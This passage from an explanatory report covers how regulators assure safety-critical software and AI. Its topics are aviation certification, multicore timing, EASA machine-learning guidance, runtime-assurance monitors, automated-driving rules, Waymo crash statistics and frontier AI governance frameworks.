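In another defence, the computer scientist John Rushby argues that development assurance gives grounds for believing that a program has no serious faults, and a program without faults will not fail however long it runs. The assessor can then combine this belief with hours of successful flight, as in the Bayesian calculation for reactor software. This argument explains the contribution of reviews and test coverage better than a failure rate does. But the initial belief has to come from the record of earlier programs, so the assessor must assume that the next team will be as careful as previous ones.

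Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a wrong reading from one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it. MCAS did what its requirements specified, so more thorough testing against those requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

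Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA revised its circular partly to implement it. Manufacturers that rely on pilots to correct a failure should now verify that the pilots will recognise the warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate how likely a pilot is to make a mistake, so this part of the argument depends on judgement, as the software level does.

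### Programs that compete for memory

A program can fail by delivering the right answer too late. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), or AC 20-193, therefore defines determinism as the ability to produce a predictable outcome within a set period, repeatably. This is harder to achieve on a multicore processor, which runs several programs at once on separate cores, because the cores usually share memory and one program may have to wait while another uses it.

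Suppose a flight-control program must finish its work every 10 milliseconds (ms). It needs 4 ms for calculation and another 2 ms for 20,000 memory requests, which take 100 billionths of a second each. Three other cores use the same memory, which serves one request at a time and gives each core a turn. In the worst case, each of the program's requests waits for one request from each of the other cores.

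| Situation | Calculation | Own memory requests | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running alone | 4 ms | 2 ms | 0 ms | 6 ms |
| Three other cores, no restriction | 4 ms | 2 ms | 6 ms | 12 ms |
| Three other cores, each limited to 10,000 requests per cycle | 4 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms | 9 ms |

Without a restriction, the program can miss its deadline by 2 ms even though nothing has broken and its code is correct. Normal testing could easily overlook this, because nearly every run might take about 6.5 ms if the other cores were usually quiet. At 360,000 runs an hour, a worst case that occurred once in a billion runs would happen about every 2,800 hours on a single aircraft, or about every three hours across 1,000 aircraft in the air.

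The FAA therefore asks the manufacturer to find every "interference channel", any shared resource through which one program can affect another, and to verify that its remedy for each one works. The total demand on memory and internal connections must not exceed their capacity. If the manufacturer has not removed the interference, it must determine each program's longest running time by analysis and confirm it by testing on the actual processor with all the software running. A simulation is less likely to reveal interference because it may not reproduce the chip's internal mechanisms accurately.

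A manufacturer can avoid some of this work through robust partitioning, which guarantees each program its share of time and memory whatever the others do. It can then test each program separately. For level C software that does not need partitioning, the manufacturer can skip the interference analysis but must then test all the programs together. The circular does not apply if all the software is level D or E.

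The FAA sets no minimum spare time. In the example, 1 ms remains at the end of each cycle, and the manufacturer could use it up by adding a program on a fifth core with the same limit of 10,000 requests. The FAA expects manufacturers to consult the guidance again when they activate another core or add software of level A, B or C.

The circular also does not cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one core works on several programs at the same time, or moving programs freely between cores during flight. The FAA says it excluded multithreading because neither industry nor regulators have enough experience of certifying it. *Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022), the counterpart from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the same hazard in almost the same words.

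### Defining where a neural network may work

DO-178C's coverage tests are a weak check on a neural network, which performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input. A single photograph of a runway may execute nearly all of the network's code. Whether the network recognises the runway depends on the numbers it learned in training, which engineers cannot trace to requirements.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024, sets out what EASA expects to ask of such applications. Level 1 systems assist a person, while Level 2 systems work with a person and may act automatically under that person's oversight. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it when agreeing conditions for a particular project. One of its worked examples is a visual landing guidance system.

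The applicant starts by defining the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the network is designed to work. For a network that finds runways in camera images, these might be daylight, visibility of at least 5 km, a paved runway and a distance of 100 metres to 5 km. The ODD determines what data the developers must collect. Test results apply only within the ODD, so success in daylight is not evidence that the network can find a runway at night.

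EASA wants evidence that the operational design domain (ODD) contains no untested gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method EASA suggests, which is to divide the range of conditions into small boxes and check both the amount of data and the model's stability in each. Five conditions with ten bands each produce 100,000 boxes. Ten conditions produce 10 billion, more than anyone could fill with flight data. Engineers can remove impossible combinations and merge bands that make no difference, but they have to justify each decision because the removed boxes could include a dangerous gap.

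### Learning assurance

EASA's term for the rest of the evidence is learning assurance. The idea closely follows development assurance, but the mistakes to find and correct are those in the data and the training process. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA extends the usual V-shaped sequence of development, in which each design stage has a matching test stage, into a W with added stages for training and verifying the model. In outline, the developers:

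1. write requirements for the network and define its ODD;
2. collect and label data, keeping the final test data separate;
3. train the model and check its performance;
4. convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again there;
5. verify that the data, the training and the finished system meet the original requirements.

The fourth step matters for output variability because a change of processor can change a model's answers, as Suzuki found.

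Generalisation is how well a model performs on cases that it did not see in training. EASA wants a quantified bound on this. A simple one, for *n* independent test images and 99% confidence, is

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(4.605 / 2*n*).

With 10,000 images and an observed error rate of 1%, the true rate is at most about 2.5%. To reduce the margin above the observed rate from 1.5 percentage points to 0.01 percentage points, developers would need about 230 million images. Even that margin would be far above 10⁻⁹, though an error on one image does not by itself mean the aircraft fails. The system can compare successive images and ignore one that does not fit, but this helps little if the errors share a cause, such as water on the lens, which can spoil every image for a minute.

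A model is unstable if a small change in its input causes a large change in its output, for example if slightly different light moves the estimated position of the runway by 30 metres. EASA also wants to know whether the training process is stable, meaning that training again on slightly different data would produce a similar model. Stability in training is a form of reproducibility, and it shows how much an update might change the output even when the developers intended only a minor improvement.

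Robustness concerns difficult conditions. These include edge cases, where one condition is at an extreme, and corner cases, where several are. Five conditions that each have a high and a low extreme give 32 combinations in which all five are extreme, and 20 such conditions give more than a million. A random sample of ordinary flights would contain very few of these combinations, so developers have to look for them deliberately or create them in simulation.

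Developers can sometimes prove that a property holds for every input instead of testing a sample. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how researchers used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of the advice given by neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Such a program searches mathematically for an input that would break a property. If none exists, the property holds for the whole range of inputs checked. The method suits networks that take a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. It is much harder to apply to networks that take camera images, because nobody can define exactly, in terms of pixels, which images contain a runway.

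Applicants to EASA derive their own limits for generalisation, stability and robustness from the safety assessment. EASA sets no common limits, so two manufacturers could have different ones for similar systems.

### What the European proposal covers

EASA began turning these ideas into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The EU's AI Act has EASA take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account in aviation rules, rather than applying them directly to certified aircraft. EASA presents the NPA, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, as its response. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that comments were open for three months and that the proposal would prepare for AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming.

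EASA's proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without labels. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA left reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI for later. The proposal therefore would not cover a language model that advised pilots. It also would not cover software that kept learning in flight, because the concept paper behind the proposal assumes that the developer has frozen the model before approval.

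EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for the work, sets out later stages that adapt the rules for particular fields such as airworthiness, air traffic control and drones. General specifications have little effect until those rules refer to them. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described its AI work to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific and listed the first proposal but no second one.

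In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Comments closed on 12 August, and the document remains guidance.

Manufacturers also need an industry standard that does for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) is writing one, called ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025). By 2 October 2026 it was still a draft, with a target date of 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). EUROCAE also lists a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due in June 2027. Until the standard and the rules are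 final, applicants have to agree with EASA on what evidence to provide for each project.

### Learned and learning systems

In 2024, the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which are locked before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in operation. A manufacturer can complete the safety case for a learned system before the aircraft flies, but not for a learning one. If the manufacturer retrains a learned system, the result is a new version to assess, much as with other aircraft software.

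In its roadmap, the FAA favours an incremental approach, starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. The roadmap sets no limit on how far a learning system may change. A predetermined change control plan like those in medicine would not solve this for a system that learns in flight, because the plan requires a test before each release and an aircraft cannot stop mid-flight for one.

Experience with adaptive flight controls gives regulators reason for caution. NASA's X-15 rocket plane had a controller that adjusted its own sensitivity in flight. In November 1967, an X-15 entered a spin at high altitude. After the plane came out of the spin, the controller began to oscillate, which kept it from reducing its sensitivity as the air grew denser. The plane pitched violently and broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. The controller was far simpler than a neural network, but it had still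 adapted into a state it could not recover from in time.

### Runtime assurance

When a controller is too complex to verify, its safety case can rely on runtime assurance. The "safety net" that FAA describes for multicore processors is based on the same idea. It is independent of the source of the misbehaviour, so it can work even if nobody knows why the main component went wrong. For a learned or learning controller, runtime assurance works as follows:

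1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed from sensors that do not depend on that controller.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe if the command went ahead.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
5. If not, the backup takes control and flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have fully verified.
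6. The complex controller regains control only when the aircraft is well inside the limit, so that control does not switch rapidly back and forth.

The right limit depends on what the backup can do. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second, and the backup takes one second to respond and can then slow the descent by 10 metres per second every second. The aircraft loses 50 metres during the delay and 50² / (2 × 10) = 125 metres while levelling off. Allowing another 25 metres for error in the measured height, the limit must be at least 200 metres above the ground. A limit of 400 metres would be safer but would interrupt many harmless descents, and pilots may switch off a system that often intervenes needlessly.

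This method allows the controller's output to vary but limits the effects. Above 200 metres, the controller may give different commands on every flight without breaking the limit. The manufacturer can then concentrate its most rigorous work on the monitor and the backup, which are small enough for level A development. EASA reasons similarly about AI tools that aviation companies use on the ground, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs.

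The monitor still has to be extremely reliable. If the complex controller gave a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, the monitor and backup could fail on no more than one such command in a million to keep the probability of an uncorrected dangerous command at 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the monitor had silently stopped working one-thousandth of the time, that probability would be a thousand times too high. The controller and monitor also have to fail independently, so a height sensor that gave both false readings would defeat the design.

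### NASA's neural network on an F-15

NASA tested a form of runtime assurance in the 2000s on a modified F-15 fighter. A neural network adjusted the flight controls in response to damage, learning during the flight. Its commands passed through a "floating limiter", which let them vary freely within a narrow window. If a command reached the edge, the window moved slowly in that direction. If the command stayed at the edge for too long, or left a fixed outer range, the experimental system switched off and the aircraft returned to its conventional controller. The limiter therefore prevented sudden, extreme commands from reaching the control surfaces in full, but still let the network make large adjustments gradually.

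To simulate damage, the engineers froze one of the stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and help control roll. With the network's adaptation on and then off, pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, which demands precise control. In 2007 NASA's John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported that adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but that in roll the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

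The limiter was meant to stop abrupt or excessive commands from the network, but an oscillation can build up from commands that are all within the permitted range. To detect one, the designers would have needed another monitor that tracked the pilot's inputs and the aircraft's motion together over several seconds. That monitor would need its own limit and would have its own false-alarm rate, since a pilot flying in close formation also makes rapid corrections when nothing is wrong.

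## Automated vehicles compared with a competent human driver

Engineers can calculate how much height an aircraft's backup system needs to stop a descent. An automated car must also allow for what other road users will do, and it often has several safe responses. If a parked van blocks half the lane while a cyclist approaches from the other direction, the car can stop behind the van, or creep forward and pass once the cyclist has gone by. If the road is wide enough, it can pass at once. Careful drivers do all three, so a regulator that accepted only one of these responses would fail cars that drove well.

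A regulator could not require software to follow the average path of good drivers, because if half of them would steer left around a fallen ladder and half would steer right, the average path would run over the ladder. Driving rules therefore mostly limit results, such as collisions, and let the software choose among the manoeuvres that avoid them. Variation still matters when the software makes an unsafe choice in one run out of a hundred. It also matters within a single manoeuvre, because switching from one safe plan to another partway through can be dangerous, as when a car pulls out to pass a van and then brakes in the oncoming lane.

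### The cut-in test in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for long periods but can signal the driver to take over. The first version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h. Drivers may use the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

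The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For one common danger, a slower car cutting in from the next lane, the original text defines "preventable" with a formula. The system must avoid the collision if three conditions hold:

- the other car keeps a steady speed, lower than that of the automated car;
- its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front wheel reaches a line 0.3 metres inside the automated car's lane;
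- when the wheel reaches that line, the time to collision is greater than *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed *v* (in metres per second). The formula describes a car that closes the gap at full speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes steadily at 6 metres per second squared (m/s²). The car covers 0.35 × *v* metres of the gap before braking and *v*²/(2 × 6) metres while braking. Dividing the total by *v* gives the formula, 0.35 + *v*/(2 × 6) seconds.

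Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h, a closing speed of 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second.

| | Avoidable | Not avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the wheel reaches the line | 5 m | 3.5 m |
| Time to collision | 0.90 s | 0.63 s |
| Time the formula requires | 0.81 s | 0.81 s |
| Result of 0.35 s delay, then braking at 6 m/s² | Stops closing with 0.5 m to spare | Hits the other car at about 13 km/h |

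A crash breaks the rule only in the first case, but the system must still brake in the second to reduce the harm.

The formula allows the system to brake early or late, gently or hard, provided it avoids the collision. A system whose response varies can still fail. Suppose its delay averages 0.35 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds. With a 5-metre gap, the delay must be no more than 0.44 seconds to avoid a collision, so the system would crash in about 4% of runs. Yet it would have an 88% chance of passing three track tests in a row.

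### The reference driver

The formula does not cover many dangerous situations, such as when the other car brakes hard as it cuts in. In these, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, which an annex to the regulation describes in numbers. The driver notices a risk once the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, and takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 m/s².

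At a closing speed of 20 km/h, this driver needs a gap of about 10 metres on first noticing the drift, because the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before braking starts and by 3.6 metres during it. The formula is stricter if the drift becomes noticeable exactly 0.72 seconds before the wheel reaches the line, since the system must then avoid a collision whenever the gap at that moment is above 8.5 metres. On the same assumption, the formula requires more than the reference driver could achieve at every closing speed possible under the original 60 km/h limit. A slower drift would give the driver more time and could reverse the comparison.

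This reference driver reacts only to an emergency. Real drivers often ease off the accelerator when a car in the next lane begins to edge over, and the amended regulation added a second driver model that does the same. The second model can prevent some crashes that the first cannot, so the choice of model changes which crashes count as the system's failures. The United Nations text also requires the system itself to anticipate other road users' behaviour.

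A written formula or driver model makes a crash easy to judge, since investigators need only the speeds, the gap and the timing. But each formula covers only one kind of scene, and city streets have far more kinds of scene than motorways.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the new UN rules cover any system that does all the driving within a defined operational design domain. They therefore include both robotaxis and cars that drive themselves on a motorway but sometimes need the driver to take over. The rules deal with this variety by having the manufacturer argue that its system is safe.

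The UN's vehicle forum voted for the rules in June 2026, but they were not yet in force in early December. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they were expected to take effect in about a month. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to what will become UN Regulation 185. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. The underlying agreement has 62 parties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so 13 would have to object to block the regulation. More than half of the parties took part in the June vote, which was unanimous.

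Countries that apply Regulation 185 will recognise each other's approvals. The forum adopted the same requirements in Global Technical Regulation 26, under a different agreement to which the United States, China and Canada belong. That regulation binds a country only once the country writes it into its own law. The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems.

An approval under Regulation 185 involves several kinds of evidence:

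1. The manufacturer defines where and when the system will drive, and identifies the situations it could reasonably meet there.
2. It writes a safety case showing that the system handles them without unreasonable risk.
3. It supports the case with simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, and shows that its simulations are credible.
4. The authority audits the company's safety management system, the processes by which it finds and controls risks throughout the product's life.
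5. The authority reviews the safety case and may run tests of its own.
6. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports serious events quickly and broader trends periodically.

According to the forum's meeting report, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach has the advantage of covering more situations. A manufacturer can tune a car to pass a published cut-in test, but passing does not show how the car reacts to a child behind a parked van.

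The disadvantage is that the pass mark becomes vague. Regulation 185 requires, "as a general concept", at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver, but it does not set fixed reaction times for that driver. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, and would not presume any approach better than another. One company might use a reference driver who starts braking after 1.15 seconds, and another might use crash data from a population of drivers and arrive at 1.5 seconds. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the second driver would get almost 2 metres closer before braking, so the same crash could count as preventable for one manufacturer but not for the other.

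Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that comparing an automated vehicle with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria that both the company and the regulator can check. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Consumer Reports also warned that safety cases could become unreviewed company statements. The objection is weaker in countries that apply Regulation 185, because an authority must approve the vehicle before sale, but reviewers there will still have to judge each company's choice of hypothetical driver.

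Countries are already listing gaps in the text. In working papers from autumn 2026, collected by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK identified requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. Japan questioned how the rules would work for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model turns camera images into driving decisions. Its concerns include reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of a crash. An investigator who replays the recorded images through such a model may not get the same manoeuvre. Even if the manoeuvre recurs, there may be no separate record of whether the model failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one and chose the wrong path. Japan has proposed agreeing on the issues before amending the rules.

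### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a similar standard into national law. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles. The transport secretary must take the statement into account when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report each year on how authorised vehicles perform.

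The government published a consultation draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June 2026. Comments closed on 9 September, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reported that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. The ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the conditions the vehicle was designed for. The fifth principle comes closest to limiting output variability, because it requires vehicles to behave predictably, in a way that other road users understand. Two cars could choose different safe manoeuvres and both comply, but a car that repeatedly started and abandoned a lane change would not.

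A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought it was too low for machines that never get tired. The government replied that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a standard stricter than the UN rules would delay vehicles that could save lives.

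*Automated vehicles* also rejects a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, crash rates differ between types of road, and collision figures arrive only after the vehicles are in use. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons to have no target for the annual reports, which will draw on growing mileage.

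The British approach sets no numerical safety threshold and depends on observed behaviour. The government reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. Two UK agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an assessment for lane-keeping systems. It would treat a driver as careful and competent if they could qualify to train as an examiner.

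A driving test works for people because someone who can handle the ordinary junctions on the test can usually handle others. Software may not generalise in the same way. It could drive perfectly for an hour and then fail to recognise an overturned lorry, an error few licensed drivers would make. The FDA's idea of testing a medical chatbot's competence has the same weakness. In both cases, the remedy is to include unusual cases in the test and repeat them with small changes.

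### When an update needs new approval

A vehicle that passed last year may be running different software now. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs how manufacturers handle updates. It requires each manufacturer to have an audited software update management system, with a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to work out:

1. which systems the update affects, including any that depend on the software it changes;
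2. whether it alters any of the values or characteristics on which an approval was based;
3. whether it adds, changes, enables or disables a function compared with the approved vehicle.

If an update does not change the approved systems, the manufacturer records its assessment and can release the update. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer contacts the approval authority, which may extend the existing approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. The software then receives a new identification number. The United Nations text calls the identification number for lane keeping R157SWIN, and an inspector can use it to check whether a car's software matches its approval.

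A manufacturer could add new icons to the navigation screen without approval, but would clearly need approval to raise the top speed of a lane-keeping system from 60 to 130 km/h. Retraining the neural network that detects other cars is harder to classify, because the car's response to any scene may change even though its top speed, sensors and list of functions stay the same. Regulation 157 treats vehicles as different types if they differ in features that "significantly influence" the system's performance, but it gives no figure for "significantly". Regulation 156 has no such figure either, and no equivalent of the pass marks in a medical device's change control plan. Small changes could therefore add up over several updates, as they can with medical software.

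In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid a new approval for each model update. This would suit companies that update every few weeks, but regulators cannot tell from such an audit whether a particular update made the car worse, so they would still need test results that compare the new version with the old.

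### The miles needed to show safety

Crash records from public roads seem to offer a more direct comparison with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much driving such a comparison would take. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

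| What the fleet should show about deaths | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nobody dies (95% confidence) | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Its own rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A rate 20% below the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row, 275 million miles without a death, comes from the same calculation as for reactor software. If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a test without an injury needs only 3.9 million miles. Britain has about 5 deaths per billion vehicle miles, less than half the American rate, so a test without a death would take about 600 million miles there.

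Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove cars safe through test driving before selling them. Commercial fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If each drove 100 miles a day, together they would cover 292 million miles a year. But the cars run different companies' software, and they accumulate these miles only after regulators have allowed them on the road.

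### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers all the miles Waymo's cars had driven with nobody behind the wheel up to January 2025. The researchers, who work for Waymo, took the crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA and compared them with a benchmark of police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the study after peer review.

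| Kind of crash | Reduction compared with human benchmark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, all crash types | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any reported injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed, vehicles colliding at a junction | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 92%, while crashes that injured cyclists and crashes that injured motorcyclists each fell by 82%. None of the eleven crash types showed a statistically significant increase. The confidence interval for serious injuries is wide because the cars had only about two such crashes, compared with about thirteen expected from the benchmark.

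The study does not test deaths separately, and 56.7 million miles would be too few for a useful test. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have a 54% chance of causing none. Individual crashes are also hard to interpret. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Kusano and colleagues count crashes regardless of blame, for both Waymo and human drivers, which avoids arguments about fault but makes a single death even less informative about the software.

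Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of street. A regulator can learn little from it about another company's cars, or about Waymo's cars on roads that were not in the data.

### Which human driver to compare with

Kusano and colleagues use human drivers in general as the benchmark for Waymo, while the UN and British standards refer to careful and competent ones. If careful and competent drivers had half as many serious crashes as the benchmark, Waymo's observed rate, 15% of the benchmark, would be 30% of theirs. But the upper end of its interval, 61% of the benchmark, would be 22% above their rate, so the data would no longer rule out that these drivers are safer than Waymo.

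RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, objects that comparisons with an overall average can mask differences between drivers and conditions. A fleet that is slightly worse than human drivers in heavy rain could still have a good average if it is much safer at night, when some human drivers are drunk. Under the British draft principles, automated vehicles should be compared with sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places and circumstances, which partly meets this objection. The data for such a comparison are hard to find because police records include crashes but not the miles that sober, attentive people drove without crashing.

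Waymo has tried to avoid this problem by comparing its software with a model of a human driver who is always attentive and unimpaired. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona in simulation and replaced one of the vehicles involved with one driven by either the software or the model. In 16 simulations where another road user had started the conflict, the software avoided 12 crashes and the model avoided 10. The legal standard calls for this comparison, but a difference of two crashes could easily be chance, and Waymo built both the software and the model.

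Critics also point out that people do not report every crash to the police, whereas robotaxi companies must report even minor ones. This makes human drivers look safer than they are and biases the comparison against Waymo. Researchers can correct for it, but the corrections are uncertain. Insurance claims provide a partial check. A study cited in *Automated vehicles* found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury over 25.3 million Waymo miles.

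### Rare crashes and early warnings

Fewer minor crashes do not guarantee fewer deaths. A fleet could avoid nearly all the low-speed collisions that distracted people have and still contain a fault that kills someone once in 200 million miles. Every car would also share that fault, so thousands of them could make the same mistake on the first icy morning of winter, whereas human drivers may not all misjudge the same junction.

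Regulators can look for events that come before serious crashes and happen more often. In a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested indicators of crash risk on human driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that if an analyst picked one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the indicator would rank the crash as riskier 88% of the time.

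These indicators are useful for noticing a change within one fleet, but less reliable for comparing software with people, because an automated car that reacts in a fifth of a second may safely follow at a distance that would be risky for a human. They can also miss dangerous behaviour that leaves distances unchanged. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Nobody had been hurt, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. Distance measurements might have missed it too, because a car can pass a bus illegally with plenty of room.

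### Pooling miles across software versions

The 56.7 million miles came from many versions of Waymo's software. Under the strict rule for reactor software, a changed program is a new program and its count restarts from zero. If this rule applied to a robotaxi company that updates its software every month or two, no version would ever have enough miles.

Pooling miles across software versions can conceal a bad update. Suppose ten versions each drove 5.67 million miles, and the first nine had serious crashes at the pooled rate of about 0.035 per million miles. If the tenth version's rate were three times as high, its expected number of serious crashes would be 0.6, and it would have a 55% chance of having none. If it had none, the pooled rate would be slightly lower than before the update.

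Developers reply that each version builds on the last and normally improves it, so miles driven by earlier versions understate the safety of the current software. This is reasonable if the company can show that updates rarely make the software less safe. Its best evidence is a paired comparison, as with the two versions of Fibresolve. The company replays recorded scenes in simulation with the old and new software and examines every scene where the new one does worse. If 10,000 independent scenes produce no new collision, the company can be 95% confident that the update causes new collisions in less than about 0.03% of such scenes. This figure depends on the quality of the simulation and the choice of scenes, so Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible.

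An assessor could also give less weight to miles driven by older versions. If each mile from the first nine versions counted as half a mile, the pooled total would fall from 56.7 million to about 31 million. The weight depends on a judgement of how similar the versions are, and it should be lower after the company replaces its main neural network than after it corrects a map.

Regulators could test these judgements if they knew which software each car was running. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to collect the miles driven as well as the crashes, because a crash rate can't be calculated from a crash count alone. If companies reported both figures for each software version, NHTSA could compare the rates of minor crashes and near misses before and after every update, and stop combining miles from different versions when their rates diverged.

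## What frontier AI rules could adopt

A regulator of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has to choose which behaviour to limit before it can decide how much of that behaviour to accept, because these models have no single job. The same model may summarise a hospital stay, repair billing software and plan a holiday. Many also work as agents, running programs and editing files for hours with little supervision. Robotaxi software, by contrast, has the same job in every version, so a company can compare an update with the previous version by replaying recorded drives.

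### What current rules require

The main frontier AI rules in Europe and California set no numerical limit on harmful behaviour. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories define measurable tiers of risk, add a safety margin and justify the risk that remains, but they choose the tiers and the margin themselves. The chapter calls for rigorous, reproducible evaluations but doesn't specify a number of runs or a confidence level. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them set the thresholds.

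OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's response to both. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Those numbers define which risks count but don't limit how likely they may be. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability in words and decides whether a model has reached one by combining test scores with "holistic judgment". The framework mentions "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they should be. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Like a non-inferiority rule, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. The company's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, bars the release of a highly capable model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized", but it gives no figure for that either.

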